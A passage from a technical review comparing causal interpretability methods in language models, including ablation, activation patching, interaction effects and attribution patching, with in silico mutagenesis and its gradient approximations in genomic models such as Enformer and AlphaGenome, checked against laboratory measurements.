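Researchers then found similar compensation outside this task. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, reported that ablating one attention layer can cause another to compensate. This surprised them because the models had been trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might teach a network to compensate for missing parts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation across several model families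 and sizes on ordinary training text. It was usually incomplete, but it varied from prompt to prompt and sometimes overcorrected. They traced part of it to small groups of neurons and part to the step that rescales the residual stream before the output.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that "self-repair" has a simpler mechanism than the term suggests. In their account, a later component follows the same rule before and after an earlier one is ablated, rather than staying idle until the earlier one fails. For example, an early component writes $c$, a later one writes $r = -0.5c$, and the output is $y = c + r$. With $c = 2$, the later component writes −1 and the output is 1. Ablating the early component sets $c$ to 0, so the later component writes 0 and the output falls to 0. The ablation removed a contribution of 2 but lowered the output by only 1, so the later component appears to have repaired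 half the damage.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this idea on the true-or-false task with the dose scale, on which +1 leaves a neuron as it was and −1 swaps in its value from the opposite statement. They varied the dose $\lambda$ of the one or two neurons that carry most of the verdict, and measured how much each later unit $r$ supported the right answer. If the later units were spares, their contributions should stay flat and then jump once the signal became weak enough. Instead most contributions followed a straight line,

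$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda,$$

where $\mathrm{own}_r$ does not depend on the dose and $\gamma_r$ is a fixed slope. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight. It pulls against the signal, and its opposition shrinks as the signal weakens.

Across four language models, 68 of 81 later units had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. In GPT-2 small on the IOI task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights.

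This is good evidence against a hidden switch in the units Ahmad and colleagues tested. But they selected units that write words for truth or falsehood, so the result doesn't establish that most self-repair works this way. The response is also linear only between doses of +1 and −1. It levels off beyond a full swap, and replacing an activation with zero can produce a dose well outside that range.

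### Why noising and denoising disagree

The interaction effect gives the exact difference between noising and denoising. Let $x$ be the clean prompt, $x'$ the corrupted one and $M$ the component. Rearranging the definition of $\varepsilon$ gives the result that Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove for transformers:

$$\underbrace{Y(x) - Y(x, M(x'))}_{\text{loss from noising}} = \underbrace{Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x')}_{\text{gain from denoising}} + \mathrm{INT}.$$

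They call the gain from denoising the pure indirect effect, because the other components stay corrupted. The OR system has a loss of 0, a gain of 1 and an interaction of −1, while the AND system has a loss of 1, a gain of 0 and an interaction of +1. A researcher who runs both tests already has the four outputs needed to calculate INT.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive a limit on its size:

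$$|\mathrm{INT}| \le \lVert\delta_M\rVert\,\lVert\delta_B\rVert\,\max\lVert\nabla^2\Psi\rVert.$$

Here $\delta_M$ is how much changing the prompt changes the component's output, and $\delta_B$ is how much it changes everything that bypasses the component. $\Psi$ is the computation from that point to the model's output, and the last factor is the maximum curvature of $\Psi$, which also limits the accuracy of gradient methods. If the later layers were linear, the interaction would be zero no matter how much the prompts differed. A transformer always has a bypass because the residual stream carries information around every component.

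The limit suggests that similar prompts should give small interactions, and experiments support this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads by noising and again by denoising, then measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means they are identical.

| Task and corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| **Verb agreement, one noun changed from singular to plural or back** | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
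| **IOI, the two names exchanged** | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| **Gender bias** | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| **IOI, three different names** | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| **IOI, three different names** | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| **Comparing years** | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In GPT-2 medium, a list of important heads depends almost entirely on whether the researcher used noising or denoising. Vig and colleagues assumed in 2020 that there was no interaction, and their data supported this because their attention experiments changed only a pronoun. The interaction is also absent from most of the small transformers that researchers compile from hand-written programs as test cases, so working with these transformers is poor preparation for studying real models.

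Similar prompts make the two rankings agree but do not necessarily make the experiment better. When the two names are exchanged, noising ranks all four induction heads in GPT-2 small outside the top 26 of 144 heads. When three different names are used instead, it ranks one of these heads, L5H5 (head 5 in layer 5), second. The exchanged prompt still contains a repeated name, so the induction heads do almost the same work on it as on the clean prompt.

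### Interactions in the IOI circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI prompts, each paired with a prompt that had three different names. Denoising the name mover head L9H9 produced the largest gain of any head, +2.575. Its interaction was −2.281, so noising it produced a loss of only +0.294, which ranked twelfth. The four backup heads that resemble name movers fell further, from ranks 4–12 under denoising to ranks 15–128 under noising.

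Denoising misses different heads. Nine heads help the model detect that a name has occurred before: the duplicate token heads, the induction heads and the previous token heads. All nine rank in the top 26 under noising, but only L5H5 does under denoising, at rank 19 with a gain of just 0.02. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads still leaves the rest of the mechanism with no repetition to detect. Ranking heads by the pure indirect effect, which leaves out the interaction, would therefore miss a part of the circuit that the model needs.

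Interactions are also large between groups. The circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues described has 26 heads, and replacing all of them with their corrupted values lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Replacing all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The sum works out as

$$4.75 + 1.44 - 2.52 \approx 3.68,$$

where 1.44 is the loss from replacing only the 118 heads outside the circuit and −2.52 is the interaction between the two removals. (The last digit differs because of rounding.) With the circuit intact, the outside heads help the model. Once the circuit is gone they push it towards the wrong name, and removing them too raises the logit difference by 1.08. The pattern held on 860 of the 1,000 prompts. A faithfulness test, which ablates everything outside the circuit, would record the 1.44 and miss the reversal.

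Measuring a single head's interaction with the rest of the model does not show which other parts are responsible for that interaction. Removing the name movers changed the effect of three of the four backup heads that resemble them by at most 0.02, though each should have mattered more if it were a spare for them. Another backup head, L10H2, had a small interaction of −0.07 when measured alone, yet its effect rose from +0.05 to +0.31 after the name movers were removed. L11H2 went from harming the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. These results complicate the paper's summary, which links the low noising scores of backup heads to the way they take over from name movers.

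Even the sign of a pairwise interaction can be ambiguous. Removing an S-inhibition head interacted negatively with removing any of the nine repetition-detecting heads, in all 36 pairings, as in the AND system. This makes sense because the S-inhibition heads use the information that the repetition-detecting heads supply.

A positive interaction between removals is a sign of redundancy, as in the opening example, only when both parts help the model reach the right answer. The S-inhibition heads had positive interactions with the two negative name movers, but negative name movers lower the right answer's score, and they do so partly because of the S-inhibition heads. Removing one S-inhibition head, L8H6, halved the harm from both negative name movers, from 1.25 to 0.62 for one and from 0.83 to 0.41 for the other.

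### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the difference between noising and denoising to classify the connections in a circuit. They treat the inputs to each component as a logic gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one, and an ADDER gate sums them. Noising finds all the connections into AND and ADDER gates but can miss some or all of those into OR gates. Denoising finds all the connections into OR and ADDER gates but can miss those into AND gates. Running both and comparing the results gives a simple rule:

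| Found by noising | Found by denoising | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| **Yes** | No | AND |
| **No** | Yes | OR |
| **Yes** | Yes | ADDER |

A circuit can be faithful and still incomplete because of OR gates. One connection into an OR gate is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour, so a search for a small, faithful circuit will discard the others. The connection it keeps can depend on the search order or random starting values. In tests with 1,000-connection circuits for IOI, repeated runs of one greedy search method differed from one another by about 22 more connections with noising alone than with noising and denoising combined.

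Chen and colleagues tested their classification on IOI in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage, and for OR gates, removing one did little. The OR result is weak support for the classification, because the rule labels a connection OR precisely when noising failed to detect it. The AND and ADDER results are more informative, because the rule does not determine the effect of a second removal.

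Removing the combined circuits hurt the model's performance more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising, so the combined circuits captured more of what the model uses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they were no more faithful, however. The classification also depends on how many connections each search keeps. If noising keeps many more than denoising, some ADDER connections will look like AND, so Chen and colleagues keep the numbers roughly equal. The three gates also don't adequately describe components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers.

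### Paths and Shapley values

Another way to handle interactions is to score each part by its average effect over many contexts. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages the effect of adding a part to every possible combination of the other parts, weighted so that the scores of all the parts sum to the total effect. In the OR system, adding A changes the output by 0 when B is present and by 1 when B is absent, so A's Shapley value is ½. In the AND system, the two effects are 1 and 0, so the value is again ½. The scores therefore no longer show whether the parts are redundant or depend on each other.

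Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, keep more of this detail by scoring whole paths from input to output. Their small example computes $d = a + b - ab$, which is OR when $a$ and $b$ are 0 or 1. A simple way to build it is to add $a$ and $b$ directly to the output and subtract a hidden unit $c = ab$. Raise both inputs smoothly from 0 to 1 and add up the change that passes along each path:

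| Path | Contribution |
|---|---|
| **$a$ directly to $d$** | +1 |
| **$a$ through $c$ to $d$** | −½ |
| **$b$ directly to $d$** | +1 |
| **$b$ through $c$ to $d$** | −½ |

The four contributions sum to the output, 1, and the two that start at $a$ sum to its Shapley value, ½. The separate paths also show that each input's value is ½ because it adds 1 directly and subtracts ½ through the hidden unit that the two inputs share.

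In a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues found a neuron that was strongly active on images of the digit 3 but had little net effect on the model's score for 3. The 16,384 paths from the neuron to that score included strong positive and negative contributions that nearly cancelled. Measuring only the net effect could not have distinguished this neuron from one with only weak connections.

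The number of paths through a network grows exponentially with depth, so Liu and colleagues designed a search that finds the strongest ones without listing the rest. The search worked on a network with about $10^{28}$ paths. They tested it on image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina, so its value for language models is unproven. A list of the strongest paths could also miss a large effect spread over many weak ones.

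### How many joint edits would an exact answer need?

If each of $k$ parts can be present or absent, there are $2^k$ combinations, and describing the interactions fully requires the output for every combination. A DNA sequence of $L$ letters has $4^L$ versions.

| | Single edits | Edits to pairs | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The seven letters TGACTCA** | 21 | 189 | 16,384 |
| **A 600-base Basset input** | 1,800 | about 1.6 million | about $10^{361}$ |
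| **The 26 heads of the IOI circuit** | 26 | 325 | about 67 million |
| **All 144 heads of GPT-2 small** | 144 | 10,296 | about $2 \times 10^{43}$ |

An exact answer is therefore possible for one motif, but it takes a lot of computation for a small circuit and is impossible for a whole model. Testing every pair is often feasible, but it cannot detect an effect that needs three or more parts. *Epistatic Net allows the sparse spectral regularization of deep neural networks* describes the same problem for networks that predict the effects of mutations. For longer sequences, its method evaluates a small, carefully chosen subset of the combinations, assuming that only a few of the possible interactions matter.

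For language models, testing components in growing sets is a partial remedy. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) studied how Pythia-410M responds to the number of times two symbols appear in a prompt. They built sets of up to 12 heads, adding one head at a time. After each addition, they scored the whole set by how much of the response disappeared when they zeroed its outputs and how much returned when they patched them. The combined score, out of a maximum of 2, was 0.02 to 0.17 higher than for the same number of heads chosen by single-head patching scores, depending on how the symbols were ordered. Joint testing helped in every case, but the single-head scores already worked fairly well on this task.

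Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should treat interactions as information about the model rather than as error to remove. The IOI results support this view. The interaction separates heads that overlap with the rest of the model from heads that depend on it, and removing the interaction from the scores drops eight of the nine repetition-detecting heads out of the top 26. The case for using this as a general method is weaker, because they could interpret the numbers using earlier work by Kevin Wang and colleagues, who had established what each group of heads does, partly by ablating whole groups. In a model without that groundwork, a large interaction is a reason to test a component jointly with others, but it does not show which others to test.

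Whether an interaction distorts a result also depends on the question. If a researcher wants to know what will happen when one head fails in an otherwise intact model, the loss from noising is the right measure, and it should include the effect of the interaction. Likewise, ISM gives the relevant prediction for a patient with a single mutation, even if a second copy of the motif compensates for the damage. But single-edit results are unreliable for deciding which parts can be removed together, because two motifs with no individual effect may still be jointly essential.

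## Can gradients stand in for the edits?

Exact ISM and activation patching run the model once for every edit, so a full map of one AlphaGenome input can take weeks. Language models can require even more runs. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, which has about 2.7 billion neuron activations that a researcher could patch on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Researchers in both fields therefore often estimate the effects from the model's gradient, which covers every possible edit at once.

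### One formula for both fields

A gradient records how fast the output changes when each number inside the network changes slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that also drives training, computes all of these rates in one backward pass. Let $h$ be the original value of a one-hot column or an activation, $h'$ its replacement, and $f$ the model's output as a function of that value. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the curve of $f$ with its tangent at $h$:

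$$f(h') \approx f(h) + (h' - h)\cdot\nabla f(h), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{effect} \approx (h' - h)\cdot\nabla f(h).$$

The estimate is exact if $f$ is a straight line between the two values.

In DNA, a substitution moves the 1 in a column from the original base $b_0$ to the new base $b$. If $g_{i,b}$ is the gradient for base $b$ at position $i$, the formula becomes

$$\Delta(i,b) \approx g_{i,b} - g_{i,b_0}.$$

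Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024), in *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*, call this gradient approximation Taylor ISM, or TISM. If a position holds an A, and the gradients there are 0.5 for A, 0.1 for C, −0.2 for G and 0.2 for T, subtracting A's gradient from each of the others gives estimated effects of −0.4 for changing the A to C, −0.7 for changing it to G and −0.3 for changing it to T.

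Attribution patching applies the same formula to activations, with $h$ and $h'$ as a component's activations on the two prompts. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced it as a fast approximation to activation patching. It estimates the effect of patching every component using two forward passes and one backward pass. In GPT-2 XL, patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 runs, and Nanda estimates that attribution patching reduces the computation by a factor of about 30,000.

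### When the gradient is nearly zero

A tangent is a poor guide if the curve is flat at the starting point and steep further on. Attention weights behave like this. If a patch changes how well one token matches what a head is looking for, and the other tokens stay the same, the head's weight on that token follows the curve $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the token's match score relative to the others. Here is what happens when a patch moves $s$ from 6 to 0, and when the reverse patch moves it back:

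| Patch | Weight before | Gradient | Estimated change | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$s$ from 6 to 0** | 0.998 | 0.0025 | −0.015 | −0.498 |
| **$s$ from 0 to 6** | 0.5 | 0.25 | +1.5 | +0.498 |

At $s = 6$ the weight is saturated, meaning it is so close to its maximum that a small change in the score hardly changes it. The real patch halves the weight, but the gradient estimate of that change is about 34 times too small, so a researcher who ranked components by estimated effect would probably discard this one. An estimate that starts from the middle of the curve is instead three times too large. It implies a weight of 2, but attention weights cannot exceed 1.

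DNA models can have the same problem. For example, a ReLU unit that detects a motif might have an input of −0.5 when the DNA is one letter short of that motif. Its output and gradient are then both 0. Adding the missing letter would increase the input by 1 and raise the output to 0.5, but the gradient-based estimate of this effect is 0. Gradients can therefore easily miss mutations that create a motif.

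### How closely TISM follows ISM

Sasse and colleagues tested TISM on a model that predicts accessibility in 81 types of mouse immune cell from 251 bases of DNA. They compared it with exact ISM on 9,158 sequences from a chromosome left out of training, which gave about 742,000 pairs of maps. The average correlation within a pair was 0.7, and 87% of pairs reached at least 0.6. The two methods mostly showed the same motifs, though some TISM maps contained motifs absent from the ISM maps.

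A correlation of 0.7 means the estimates account for only about half of the variance in the exact effects. In defence of TISM, Sasse and colleagues retrained the model from different random starting weights and found that ISM maps from two copies correlated at only 0.58, so the approximation causes less disagreement than retraining does. That is a reasonable defence if the aim is to learn about cells, because a biologist shouldn't rely on details that change from one copy to the next. But it doesn't help someone who wants to know what one particular model does, since exact ISM measures that model's responses without error.

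The approximation also became less accurate as the model's predictions improved. The average correlation between TISM and ISM was 0.85 after seven passes through the training data, but 0.71 after eleven, when the model's predictions were at their best. Sasse and colleagues suspect that the model first learns effects that add up, and only later the interactions between letters that a linear formula can't represent. A version of the model with ReLU units throughout predicted accessibility just as well, but its correlation was only 0.61.

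*Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* reports a similar pattern in models that classify RNAs as protein-coding or non-coding. One model was trained only to classify, while a more accurate one was also trained to predict the start of the protein. Gradient estimates agreed acceptably with ISM in the weaker model. In the more accurate model, even the best gradient method did substantially worse than the worst method did on the weaker model. That best method, which averages gradients along part of the path from the real sequence towards a sequence of one repeated base, did improve on the plain Taylor formula.

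Gradient scores averaged over many RNAs were much more reliable than those for any single RNA. When the study averaged mutation effects by position along the RNA, the more accurate model's gradient-based profiles correlated with the ISM profiles at 0.83 for coding RNAs and 0.97 for non-coding ones.

### Gradients that point away from real DNA

*Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023) traced a further problem with gradients on DNA to the one-hot format. The four entries of a valid column always add up to 1, but backpropagation treats them as independent numbers. The gradient therefore also includes the effect of raising all four together, which does not correspond to any change in a DNA sequence. Training does not determine how the network responds to such a change.

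Two networks can fit the data equally well and still have different gradients. Suppose we add $3(A + C + G + T - 1)$ to a network's output, where the letters stand for the entries at one position. The bracket is zero for every real sequence, so no prediction changes, but all four gradients rise by 3. In the earlier example, they become 3.5, 3.1, 2.8 and 3.2. Gradient times input, a popular score that takes the gradient of the base that is present, rises from 0.5 to 3.5.

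The correction is to subtract the mean of the four gradients at each position:

$$g^{\text{corrected}}_{i,b} = g_{i,b} - \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{b'} g_{i,b'}.$$

This gives the A a score of 0.35 before and after the change. Sasse and colleagues show that centring the TISM estimates, as researchers do with ISM scores, gives exactly the corrected score. The estimates for individual substitutions don't need the correction, because each is a difference between two gradients and the shared amount cancels.

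In the networks that Majdandzic and colleagues examined, the gradient pointed more than 45° away from the simplex at about 10–20% of positions, which means its meaningless part was larger than its meaningful part there. They recommend always applying the correction, which consistently brought the maps closer to the known answer on artificial sequences with planted motifs.

The correction removes only one source of error. Real sequences occupy only the corners of the simplex, where one entry is 1 and the rest are 0, but a gradient depends on the network's outputs just beside a corner. Let $p$ be the entry for A. A network that outputs $p$ and one that outputs $p^2$ give the same output for every real sequence, since $0^2 = 0$ and $1^2 = 1$. Replacing the A lowers both outputs by 1. But the gradients at $p = 1$ are 1 and 2, so TISM predicts a drop of 1 for the first network and 2 for the second,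 with or without the correction. ISM avoids this error because it runs the model only on real sequences.

In the same example, TISM and ISM disagree about the output $p^2$ even though it depends on a single letter. This counts against Sasse and colleagues' proposal to use such disagreement to find sequences with strong interactions between letters. Nagai and colleagues say that a model trained for accuracy can learn a function that is rough around a given sequence, which makes gradient-based maps unstable even when the model predicts held-out DNA well.

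### Which components attribution patching misses

Nanda compared attribution patching with real patches on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The estimates were good for the outputs of attention heads and for most layers, but bad for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP layer.

Gradient estimates for the residual stream are inaccurate largely because a normalisation step rescales the stream before each layer uses it. In a simplified two-dimensional version that rescales every vector to length 1, replacing (2, 0) with (−2, 0) reverses the rescaled vector from (1, 0) to (−1, 0). But making (2, 0) slightly longer or shorter leaves the rescaled vector at (1, 0), so the gradient in that direction is zero and so is the estimated effect of the patch. The problem is much milder for a single head, which contributes only a small part of the stream, usually in a different direction from the total.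 Nanda suggests treating the scaling factor as a constant when computing the gradient.

Kramár and colleagues ran a larger test on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They patched individual attention components and neurons to measure their true effects, then compared how many runs each method would need to find the largest effects. Attribution patching beat all the alternatives, including patching components in random groups. It was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated snippets of text. But it ranked some important components far too low.

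One was saturated attention, as in the table above. The remedy recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patch and uses the gradient only for the later steps. In the example, this replaces the estimated change of −0.015 with the true −0.498. Doing this for every head and position takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The other was cancellation. Say a neuron raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a true effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, ten times too small. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the gradient once for each layer, with that layer's contribution blocked, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the −0.9 leaves the direct effect of 1. Among the three neurons whose ranks improved most, two had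 direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. The third had no direct effect, so this kind of cancellation can't explain its improvement.

The method with both repairs, called AtP\*, found the important components more reliably than plain attribution patching. The second repair helps less when researchers average over many pairs of prompts, because cancellation tends to be specific to one pair. Kramár and colleagues tested only the ranking of components and present no evidence on how close the estimated effects are in size to the true ones.

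### Faster ISM without approximation

ISM can be done with less computation, even without gradients. Many DNA models are built from convolutional layers, in which each output depends only on a short stretch of the layer below, so one mutation leaves most of the network's internal values unchanged. A tool called fastISM saves the values from the original sequence and recomputes only the ones a mutation affects, which gives the same result as ordinary ISM. Its documentation gives the example of a mutation in the middle of a 1,000-base input to a network like Basset. The mutation changes 19 positions after the first convolution, 7 of 333 after the next stage and 5 of 83 after the stage after that.

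Nair, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020), in *fastISM*, measured the time for 100 sequences of 1,000 bases:

| Model | Standard ISM | fastISM | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Basset, one output** | 27.4 s | 2.7 s | 0.04 s |
| **BPNet, 1,001 outputs** | 46.1 s | 29.0 s | 41.5 s |

For Basset, the exact method is ten times faster than before but still far slower than a gradient. For BPNet, which predicts a profile of protein binding along the sequence, the exact method is faster. One run of the model shows how a mutation affects all 1,001 outputs, while a gradient needs a separate backward pass for each output. The exact method saves little time over standard ISM on BPNet because the model's later layers draw on wide stretches of DNA, so a mutation soon affects much of the network. Attention layers, which can connect all positions at once, leave even less computation to reuse.

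*Accelerating in silico saturation mutagenesis using compressed sensing* (Schreiber, 2022) describes another exact method, Yuzu. In tests by Sasse and colleagues, Yuzu was five to ten times faster than ISM, but they could not run it on sequences longer than 2,000 bases. Gradients save the most time on longer sequences. For ten sequences of 20,000 bases, ISM took 1 hour 42 minutes and TISM took less than a second.

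Activation patching allows a similar but smaller reduction in computation. A researcher who patches layer 20 can start the run at that layer from saved activations. Averaged over all layers, this roughly halves the computation, which helps little when there are 2.7 billion neuron activations to test.

### What to screen and what to run

Gradients are well suited to choosing which edits to run. A real patch reveals when a gradient screen has ranked a component too high, but components wrongly ranked near the bottom never get a real patch, which is why Kramár and colleagues concentrated on false negatives. They also propose checking the discarded components by patching random subsets of them, comparing the subsets with and without a given component, and calculating how large an effect the screen could have missed. The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up, so strong interactions between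 components would make it less trustworthy.

Gradients are also a reasonable choice for finding motifs that recur across thousands of sequences, because errors in individual maps partly average out. They are not enough to determine how much one patient's mutation changes a prediction. They also can't show that a letter or head is unimportant, because a saturated component has a gradient near zero too. In both cases, making the real edit takes only a few runs. Researchers can usually patch whole layers directly because there are so few of them, and the linear estimate is least reliable for whole layers.

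*Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* advises comparing gradients with exact edits on a sample before relying on them for a large scan. A good result on an earlier or simpler model can't replace this check, because in both DNA and RNA the gradient approximation was worse for the models that predicted best.

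## Do in silico mutagenesis results match measured biology?

An ISM scan shows how a model responds to each mutation, but a cell may respond differently. Researchers have several ways to find out.

### The available checks

In *Leveraging genomic deep learning models for the prediction of non-coding variant effects*, Kathail, Bajwa and Ioannidis (2024) divide the evidence into experiments on altered DNA and observations of natural genetic variation in people. ISM results can also be compared with catalogues of known binding sites.

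| Check | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Reporter assay** | The activity of a short piece of DNA, with and without a mutation, beside a gene whose output is easy to measure | The DNA is usually outside its normal place in the genome |
| **CRISPR edits** | The effect of silencing an element, or rewriting a few of its letters, at its normal place | Dense sets of edits are feasible at only a few sites |
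| **Known binding sites** | The positions where a protein binds | They give a location, not how much each letter matters |
| **Differences between people** | Which variants go with higher or lower expression of a gene | People inherit neighbouring variants together, so it is often unclear which one is responsible |

The closest experimental counterpart of an ISM scan is a reporter assay that measures the effect of every single-base change in an element. Martin Kircher and colleagues published a large set of these measurements in 2019, and many researchers have since used it to test models.

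Accuracy figures also depend on the task. A model may have to pick out the variants that matter, predict whether they raise or lower activity, or predict by how much. Kathail and colleagues warn that researchers can accidentally make the first task too easy by taking the harmless variants from stretches of DNA that do nothing. A model can then succeed by recognising which stretches are functional, even if it has learned little about which letters in them matter.

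### What Enformer got right and wrong

In 2023 the leading model of gene expression was Enformer, which takes about 196,000 bases of DNA as input. To test it, Karollus, Mauermeier and Gagneur (2023), in *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters*, recreated the DNA sequences used in laboratory experiments, ran the model on them and compared its predictions with the measurements.

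Enformer did well on promoters. Its predictions correlated at 0.68 with the measured strength of about 2,300 short fragments, mostly known promoters. They also correlated with the measured effects of inserting 133 different binding sites into two background sequences, at 0.75 for one background and 0.73 for the other.

ISM also helped explain why expression fell sharply in one promoter when experimenters placed a motif called the TATA box around 50 bases before the start of the gene. Karollus and colleagues ran an ISM scan there and found that the prediction depended most on the letters ATTGG, part of another known motif, the CAT box. The inserted TATA box had probably overwritten the CAT box, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that a TATA box works badly at that position.

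Enformer did much worse on enhancers, which raise a gene's activity and can lie far from it. Karollus and colleagues shuffled the letters of each enhancer 25 times, averaged the change in predicted expression, and compared it with experiments that had silenced the same enhancers in cells. The median change across 522 validated enhancers was about 20% in the cells and about 4% in the model. Selection may explain some of this gap, since the experiments detect large effects more easily and so tend to validate the enhancers that look strongest, but it seems unlikely to explain a fivefold difference. The predicted effects also shrank much faster with distance from the gene than the measured ones did.

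Most of Enformer's long input made little difference to its predictions. When Karollus and colleagues blanked out everything except the central 1,001 bases, Enformer still explained about two-thirds as much variation in expression as with the full input. The outer two-thirds of the input added only about 1%, although it contains about a quarter of the validated enhancers within range. Karollus and colleagues suggest that distant enhancers are hard to learn because enhancer-like sequences are equally common at every distance, while the enhancers that act on a gene are mostly near it. A flat ISM map over a distant enhancer was therefore weak evidence that the enhancer did nothing.

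Two other studies from 2023, by Huang and colleagues and by Sasse and colleagues, tested models on the genomes of individual people. For most genes, the models were poor at predicting how expression differs between people, as Kathail and colleagues recount. This task depends heavily on the sign of each variant's effect. If a gene's expression differs between people mainly because one variant raises it, a model that predicts a decrease will rank carriers below non-carriers, even if it predicts the gene's average expression perfectly. Later, fine-tuning on people's genomes allowed such models to match simple linear ones, but only for the genes included in the fine-tuning.

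Kathail and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers used CRISPR prime editing, which makes precise changes to DNA in living cells, to rewrite five letters at a time across one promoter and one distant enhancer. Enformer's predicted effects on expression correlated moderately with the measurements for the promoter but very weakly for the enhancer. The enhancer correlation became moderate when the researchers instead used the predicted effects on accessibility at the enhancer, scaled by the measured effect of the whole enhancer on the gene. Enformer had apparently learned something about which letters matter inside the enhancer, but not how much the enhancer affects the gene's expression.

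### Deleting binding sites near *Sox2*

*Iterative improvement of deep learning models using synthetic regulatory genomics* (2025) describes a test of Enformer on much larger edits. In mouse stem cells, an earlier project had replaced a 43,000-base control region of the gene *Sox2* with redesigned versions. Enformer's predictions of *Sox2* expression did not correlate with the measurements. Enformer also failed to predict that deleting the whole control region silences the gene. However, the predicted accessibility of the region, summed over its elements, correlated well with measured expression across 70 versions.

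The researchers then examined individual binding sites in two neighbouring elements by moving a 16-base deletion along both, replacing the deleted bases with blanks (N). The predictions matched laboratory deletions for two essential regions but missed an essential cluster of binding sites. There was also no predicted effect of a deletion in one element on the accessibility of its neighbour, although in cells each element greatly increases the other's activity.

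The blanks could explain the missed cluster, since N can have an effect of its own. Enformer also overestimated the activity of versions of the region with moderately harmful deletions. The blanks are less likely to explain this mismatch, because the researchers seem to have given Enformer the real laboratory sequences for versions in which particular binding sites had been deleted or mutated.

Fine-tuning on the 70 versions reduced Enformer's errors on 86 unseen versions but did not correct the predicted effect of distance. In cells, the control region activates *Sox2* less strongly the further away it is, but Enformer predicted almost no change with distance, before or after fine-tuning.

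### AlphaGenome on measured variants

AlphaGenome does better than Enformer but has some of the same weaknesses. Avsec and colleagues tested it on a benchmark of reporter assays that measured the effects of single-base changes. Its accessibility predictions for the matching cell type had a correlation of 0.57 with the measured effects, about the same as two earlier models. Combining its predictions for many cell types and kinds of measurement, with weights fitted to this sort of data, raised the correlation to 0.65.

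Avsec and colleagues also tested AlphaGenome on variants associated with expression differences between people. The average rank correlation between predicted and observed effects was 0.49, compared with 0.39 for Borzoi, the best earlier model. Over 17,675 variants, the rank correlation was 0.50 with signs included but only 0.10 when they compared sizes alone. AlphaGenome is therefore often right about whether a variant raises or lowers expression, but its scores poorly predict which of two variants has the larger effect. It predicted sizes more accurately for accessibility, where the ordinary correlation was 0.74 with signs and 0.45 without.

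AlphaGenome was better than Borzoi at identifying enhancers more than 10,000 bases from their genes, but it still underestimated the effects of very distant ones. Avsec and colleagues did not test it on personal genomes, but a later study, *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*, did so for 300 genes and found a significant improvement over Enformer.

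The largest recent comparison is *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026), from July. It covers 20,549 single-base variants in 15 of the elements that Kircher and colleagues had measured. For each variant, the score was the predicted change in the RNA of the gene that the element regulates. The study compares how AlphaGenome ranked the variants within each element, and how widely its predicted effects were spread relative to the measured ones. A spread ratio of 1 would be a perfect match. Grouping the elements by distance gives these medians:

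| | 8 elements within 500 bases of the gene's start | 7 elements at least 9,700 bases away |
|---|---|---|
| **Rank correlation with measured effects** | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| **Spread of predictions relative to measurements** | 2.26 | 0.20 |

The predicted effects varied too much near a gene and too little far from it, so a score that is unremarkable in a promoter can be exceptional in a distant enhancer. In a single ranking of variants from all 15 elements by the size of their scores, a variant with a measurable effect outranked one without in only about 56% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Rescaling the scores within each element raised this to 59%, but with so few elements the improvement could be due to chance.

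The median correlation over all 15 elements is only 0.19, and the highest is 0.52, so the study's conclusion that AlphaGenome ranks variants well within an element is generous.

Its conclusion about distance also needs some caution, because the assay puts an enhancer beside the reporter gene, while AlphaGenome predicts the effect on the real gene, which may be 100,000 bases away. A mutation could affect the reporter strongly but the real gene only weakly, so even a perfect model might show some of this shrinkage.

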